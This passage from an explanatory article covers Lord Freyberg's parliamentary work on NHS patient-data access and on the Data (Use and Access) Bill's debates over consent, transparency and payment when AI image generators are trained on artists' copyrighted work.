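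Freyberg accepted that patients must be able to opt out. In January 2020 he called trust "the real asset" and asked ministers for "radical transparency" about data deals. His warning about opt-outs proved reasonable, although trade was not the cause. The House of Lords Library (2026) notes that another plan to collect GP records was suspended after public concern, and cites a 2021 *Guardian* headline saying that millions had opted out. It also reports 2024 NHS England research in which people trusted the NHS most with their data, and drug and technology companies least. Those companies are the customers most able to pay. Open licences would show patients who was using their records and on what terms, but would do little for someone who objects to any company, British or American, profiting from those records.

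### Access in late 2026

Researchers can apply to use patient data, with identifying details removed, through a national secure database and ten regional ones. They still complain of delays, and around 80 per cent of patient data is not organised in a standard way. In July 2026, 5.69 per cent of patients had opted out of sharing their data for research and planning. Security also remains a worry. In April 2026, UK Biobank data downloaded by approved researchers appeared for sale online.

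In April 2025 the government responded to the delays by announcing the Health Data Research Service, with £500 million of public money and £100 million from the Wellcome charity. The service is meant to give approved researchers a single point of access to linked GP, hospital, prescription and death records, and its first parts were due to open by the end of 2026. A single service with standard agreements is close to what Freyberg asked for in 2018. But the service's six stated goals, as listed by the House of Lords Library, are all about making data easier to find, link and use, and do not include valuing the data or securing a return for the NHS.

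## Consent, transparency and payment when AI is trained on art

Freyberg's last long campaign in the Lords was about AI systems trained on artists' work, and he pursued it through the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Kidron, a former film director, led the campaign in the House. Freyberg signed her first set of amendments and spoke for visual artists in most of the debates.

To build an image generator, a developer needs a very large number of pictures with captions. Programs called crawlers find them on the web, and the developer downloads copies. Usually, software adds random noise to each picture, and the model learns to predict that noise, using the caption as a guide. The trained model can start from pure noise and a written request, and remove the noise in steps until it has made a new picture. The model is a file of numbers and does not normally contain the pictures it learned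 from, but the developer had to copy them to train it, and copyright restricts copying.

In British law, copying a work normally needs the owner's permission. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works for computer analysis if they can lawfully read or view them. It covers only non-commercial research, so a company training a model to sell cannot rely on it. The previous government planned to extend the exception to commercial use but soon dropped the idea.

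### From Amendment 60 to the last round of ping-pong

At second reading on 19 November 2024, Freyberg told the House that AI could instantly mimic an artist's "distinctive styles and techniques", and that this was already reducing artists' commission rates and licensing income (Parallel Parliament has the speech). But copyright protects particular works, not styles, so enforcing it would give artists a say over the copying of their pictures but no claim over a new picture that merely looked like one of theirs.

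The bill widened the meaning of "scientific research" in data protection law to include commercial work, and Lord Freyberg also feared that AI companies might use the new definition to bring themselves within Section 29A. In December he moved Amendment 60, a probing amendment to remove the wider definition. He withdrew it after the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, assured him that the new definition did not affect the Copyright Act.

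Kidron's amendments 204 to 206, co-signed by a Labour peer, a Liberal Democrat and Freyberg, came up on 18 December. Amendment 204 would have made companies that marketed AI models in Britain follow UK copyright law, wherever they had trained the models. Amendment 205 would have required crawlers to identify themselves and their purpose, and barred search engines from demoting artists who blocked crawlers. Amendment 206, the training transparency duty, would have made developers disclose what they had collected.

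The government had opened its own consultation the day before. Its preferred option would let AI developers train commercially on any work unless the owner had opted out, which it called rights reservation. In return, developers would provide some transparency. Freyberg called this "an incredibly unfair trade-off".

Kidron brought her proposals back at report stage on 28 January 2025, and the Lords passed them by 145 votes to 126. Complete Music Update's *UK government is "giving away the property rights" of creators, warn Lords* (2025) describes the result as a surprise defeat for the government, which later used its Commons majority to remove the clauses.

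Kidron asked for less in each of the next three versions. On 12 May she proposed requiring ministers to write disclosure rules within 12 months, with separate provision for small firms and for AI companies based in Britain. Her 19 May version let ministers publish their report on copyright first. The Commons rejected it because it "would involve charges on public funds", according to the official reason UK Parliament published. By 2 June she was asking only for a ministerial statement and a draft bill.

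In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), Freyberg supported the June version, calling it "the right to know when your work is taken". He said it involved "no new law" and "no regulatory burden", which seems to conflict with the amendment's call for a draft bill. He pointed out that 31 American states had passed AI laws, but did not say how many of them required companies to disclose their training data.

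Ministers argued that Parliament should not settle the outcome before anyone had analysed the consultation responses from 11,500 people and organisations. According to Westminster Brief, Jones offered some concessions on 2 June. The government's report would appear within nine months instead of 12, and it would cover models trained overseas and how to enforce the rules. Kidron welcomed these changes but thought them too small to matter. She complained that ministers had rejected one version as too comprehensive and the next as too soon.

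Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a crossbencher and composer, made the last attempt on 11 June. His amendment would have changed the 1988 Act to make AI companies state publicly which copyright works they had used without a licence and how they had got them. Berkeley thought the Commons could not reject his version on grounds of cost, because copyright owners enforce that Act themselves through the courts.

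Freyberg argued that the amendment only extended an existing rule that users of copyright works report their use to collecting societies such as DACS (Parallel Parliament). The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because those reports mostly come from organisations that already deal with the societies, whereas the AI companies he was criticising had avoided dealing with them.

Berkeley withdrew the amendment without a vote. According to Westminster Brief, he told the House that "enough probably is enough", and that he did not want to put government peers who were torn through another vote. The bill became law that month without a disclosure duty.

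### Consent and the opt-out

Lord Freyberg's case for consent began with the claim that the law was already clear. He told the House in December 2024 that it was "completely untrue" to say otherwise, and that using copyright work without a licence was "theft on a mass scale". Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, was more cautious. Her committee had heard "contrasting interpretations" of the law and concluded that the principles were clear but applying them to AI was complex (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*). She still supported Kidron's amendments. By late May 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, was calling the law "very certain" but "not fit for purpose", so the debate was now largely about whether Parliament should change it.

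Freyberg was probably right about a company that copies pictures in Britain to build a commercial product. Section 29A would hardly need its limit to non-commercial research if everyone else could copy freely. But many developers train their models abroad, where the law was much less clear. Freyberg partly admitted this in the same December speech, when he said Amendment 204 would settle "ongoing arguments" about training in other countries.

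This soon mattered in a case that the picture agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected that argument in November, finding that the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about trade marks, because some generated images had carried versions of its watermark.

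In November 2026, Getty asked the Court of Appeal to overturn the copyright ruling. The appeal could not settle everything, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. Even a win for Getty would leave open whether training in Britain infringes copyright, because Getty had abandoned that part of its case. Amendment 204 would have dealt with Getty's problem directly by applying British rules to any model marketed in Britain.

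Freyberg's second argument was that an opt-out could not work in practice. He made it most fully on 30 January 2025, two days after the report stage vote, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries*. If an artist opts out and a museum visitor then posts a photograph of her work on a social network whose terms allow AI training, the opt-out does not carry over to the photograph. Freyberg said artists would have to accept the training or demand that museums ban photography, and that a ban would undo decades of progress in opening up art to the public, a cause he had worked on for years.

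He also said that artists need people to find their work through search engines, and that many could not block AI crawlers without risking their place in the results. A professional photographer may take thousands of pictures in a day, he added, and each is a separate copyright work to protect. He said an opt-out would also come too late for work that developers had already copied.

A rule requiring consent would not remove anyone's pictures from existing models either, and it would not stop the museum visitor from posting the photograph. But it would change who bears the risk when that happens. The visitor cannot license someone else's painting, so a developer who trained on the photograph could be liable to the artist. With an opt-out, the developer could say that it had no notice that the picture was off limits.

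The government's partial answer was that it would introduce the exception only alongside "effective, accessible, and widely adopted" ways of opting out. Freyberg replied that nobody in the world had built such a system, and he objected that ministers alone would decide when one was good enough. Stowell's committee had also warned against copying the European Union's opt-out, but Stowell pointed out that Kidron's transparency rules would work equally well with an opt-out or a consent rule.

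### What disclosure would tell an artist

AI companies resisted disclosure partly because they regard their choice of training data as a trade secret. Freyberg accepted in January 2025 that this was a real business concern. He suggested that companies give the information in confidence to bodies representing creators, which could use it to arrange licences. DACS, for example, could search a company's records for its members' work without rivals seeing them. This was a sensible compromise, though it would do less for artists who don't belong to such a body. Berkeley's amendment dropped the idea in favour of a public statement.

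Freyberg used Midjourney, another image generator, to argue for disclosure. He said artists in the United States had sued only after a leak named more than 16,000 artists whose work the company had allegedly used. In fact, the artists first sued in January 2023, and the list emerged later that year.

An illustrator who found her name on it would learn that the company was interested in her style, but not whether it had copied any of her pictures, which ones, or where it had found them. Amendment 206 would have made the company disclose which web addresses its crawlers had visited, what type of data they took and when, in enough detail to identify individual works. She might discover that the company had taken 30 of her book illustrations from her publisher's website in the spring of 2023. She could then check whether she or the publisher owned the rights, and whether the site's settings disallowed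 crawling at the time. If she owned the rights, she could ask for a fee for the 30 pictures. She still would not know how much they had influenced the model, and she could easily miss copies that other people had posted elsewhere.

Lord Tarassenko, who had supported Kidron on health data, thought the duty was unworkable. He had founded two AI companies and written three books that were in copyright. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), he said that a developer who spent one second checking the copyright status of each of the billion items in a typical language model's training set would need 31 years and eight months. Checking the data for the much smaller models that British firms were building would still take about four months. He accepted that training on pirated books, or on articles behind a paywall, was plainly illegal.

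The arithmetic is right but assumes that the developer checks one item at a time. A computer running a thousand checks at once would finish the billion in under 12 days. Tarassenko also raised a harder problem, which is that Britain has no copyright register in which to look up the answer.

Freyberg replied the same day with the example of LAION, a public dataset that developers have used to train image models. It lists more than 5 billion images, and companies already offer services that search it for a particular owner's work (Parallel Parliament). LAION shows that a developer can keep a list of what it has collected, but the dataset consists mostly of web addresses and captions and does not establish who owns each picture.

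How much Tarassenko's objection matters therefore depends on how Parliament words the duty. If developers only have to list the web addresses they collected from, they don't need to work out who owns the material, because owners can search the list themselves. Amendment 206 came close to this. The objection applied more strongly to Berkeley's version, which asked companies to identify the copyright works they had used.

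Tarassenko had also signed a letter to Kyle that day from AI founders, investors and academics. The letter, reproduced in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Open letter on the Data Use and Access Bill* (2025), mainly objected that peers were legislating before ministers had reviewed the consultation. Freyberg said that Tarassenko's view echoed "the talking points of trillion-dollar tech corporations". This was unfair to the signatories, most of whom ran or studied much smaller British firms. His better argument, in the same speech, was that disclosure could help small companies by stopping bigger rivals from quietly using work without paying for it.

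As evidence, Tarassenko cited a poll of 500 British AI developers and investors, 66 per cent of whom said that projects would move abroad if UK data laws were stricter than those elsewhere. The respondents had a financial interest in saying so, and the question was hypothetical. The warning is still fair, because the Getty case shows that a developer who trains abroad can escape a British copyright claim.

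### Payment

Freyberg wanted AI companies to pay for licences to use artists' work. This was separate from the smart fund, which would have charged the makers of phones and laptops for private copying. As evidence that artists would take part, he cited a DACS survey of its members, in which 84 per cent of respondents said they would sign up to a scheme that paid them when an AI system used their work with their consent. He did not tell the House how many had replied or when. The figure makes it hard to portray artists as hostile to AI in general, but it gives little indication of what they would accept, because they agreed to be paid without knowing the price.

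Tarassenko objected that no developer could make deals with millions of separate owners. He also thought the market was working without a new law, and gave the example of the *Guardian*'s publisher, which had agreed a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025. An illustrator has much less bargaining power than a newspaper group. Freyberg had told the House that individual artists could not afford to go to court, so they had no credible threat that would make a company negotiate. Collective licensing, in which a body such as DACS negotiates for all its members at once, would avoid the need for millions of separate deals and partly address artists' weak bargaining position.

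The payments might still be small. If AI companies paid £50 million a year for the 5 billion images in LAION, split equally, that would be one penny per image, and an illustrator with 500 pictures in the dataset would get £5 a year. Many of the images belong to people who would never claim, which could leave more for those who did. A scheme could also pay more for work that developers particularly wanted, but somebody would have to decide whose pictures were worth more.

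In his January speech on rights reservation, Freyberg cited University of Glasgow research that found visual artists' median income was £12,500, down 47 per cent since 2010. Image generators became popular only in 2022, so they are unlikely to explain much of that fall. With incomes this low, many artists can afford to lose little more, but a licensing scheme alone might restore only a small part of what they have already lost.

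### Policy since the Act

The Act required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI. It did not give ministers a power to impose disclosure later. On 11 June Lord Forsyth had asked why they would not at least take one, and Jones had replied that their existing powers were sufficient. She clarified the remark five days later in *Letter from Baroness Jones to Lord Forsyth* (Jones, 2025), accepting that it might have suggested that a specific power already existed. A general duty to disclose would therefore probably need another Act.

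The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March 2026, six weeks before Freyberg lost his seat. That day Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option". Only 3 per cent of consultation respondents had backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Rights holders had campaigned to get people to respond, so the figure is a poor measure of public opinion, but it left ministers with very little support to cite.

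Freyberg and his allies had helped stop the opt-out, at least temporarily. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted that the government had not ruled out any of the options and planned to gather more evidence on transparency, licensing and enforcement. Screen Daily quoted the head of the actors' union Equity, who welcomed the announcement but called it a "pause".

Campaigners kept asking for the disclosure duty that the Lords had failed to secure. Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, and more than 10,000 people signed it. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that a wider review of how creators can control their work would look at "best practice on input transparency". Companies would not have to follow best practice unless Parliament made it compulsory.

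Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the Commons culture committee, asked the creative industries minister in a letter of 13 October when that review would appear (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked what he was doing to help smaller and independent creators benefit from collective licensing, and when he would open the consultation the government had promised for the summer on AI imitations of people's faces and voices. Her first question was which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright, which a recent reorganisation of government had left unclear.
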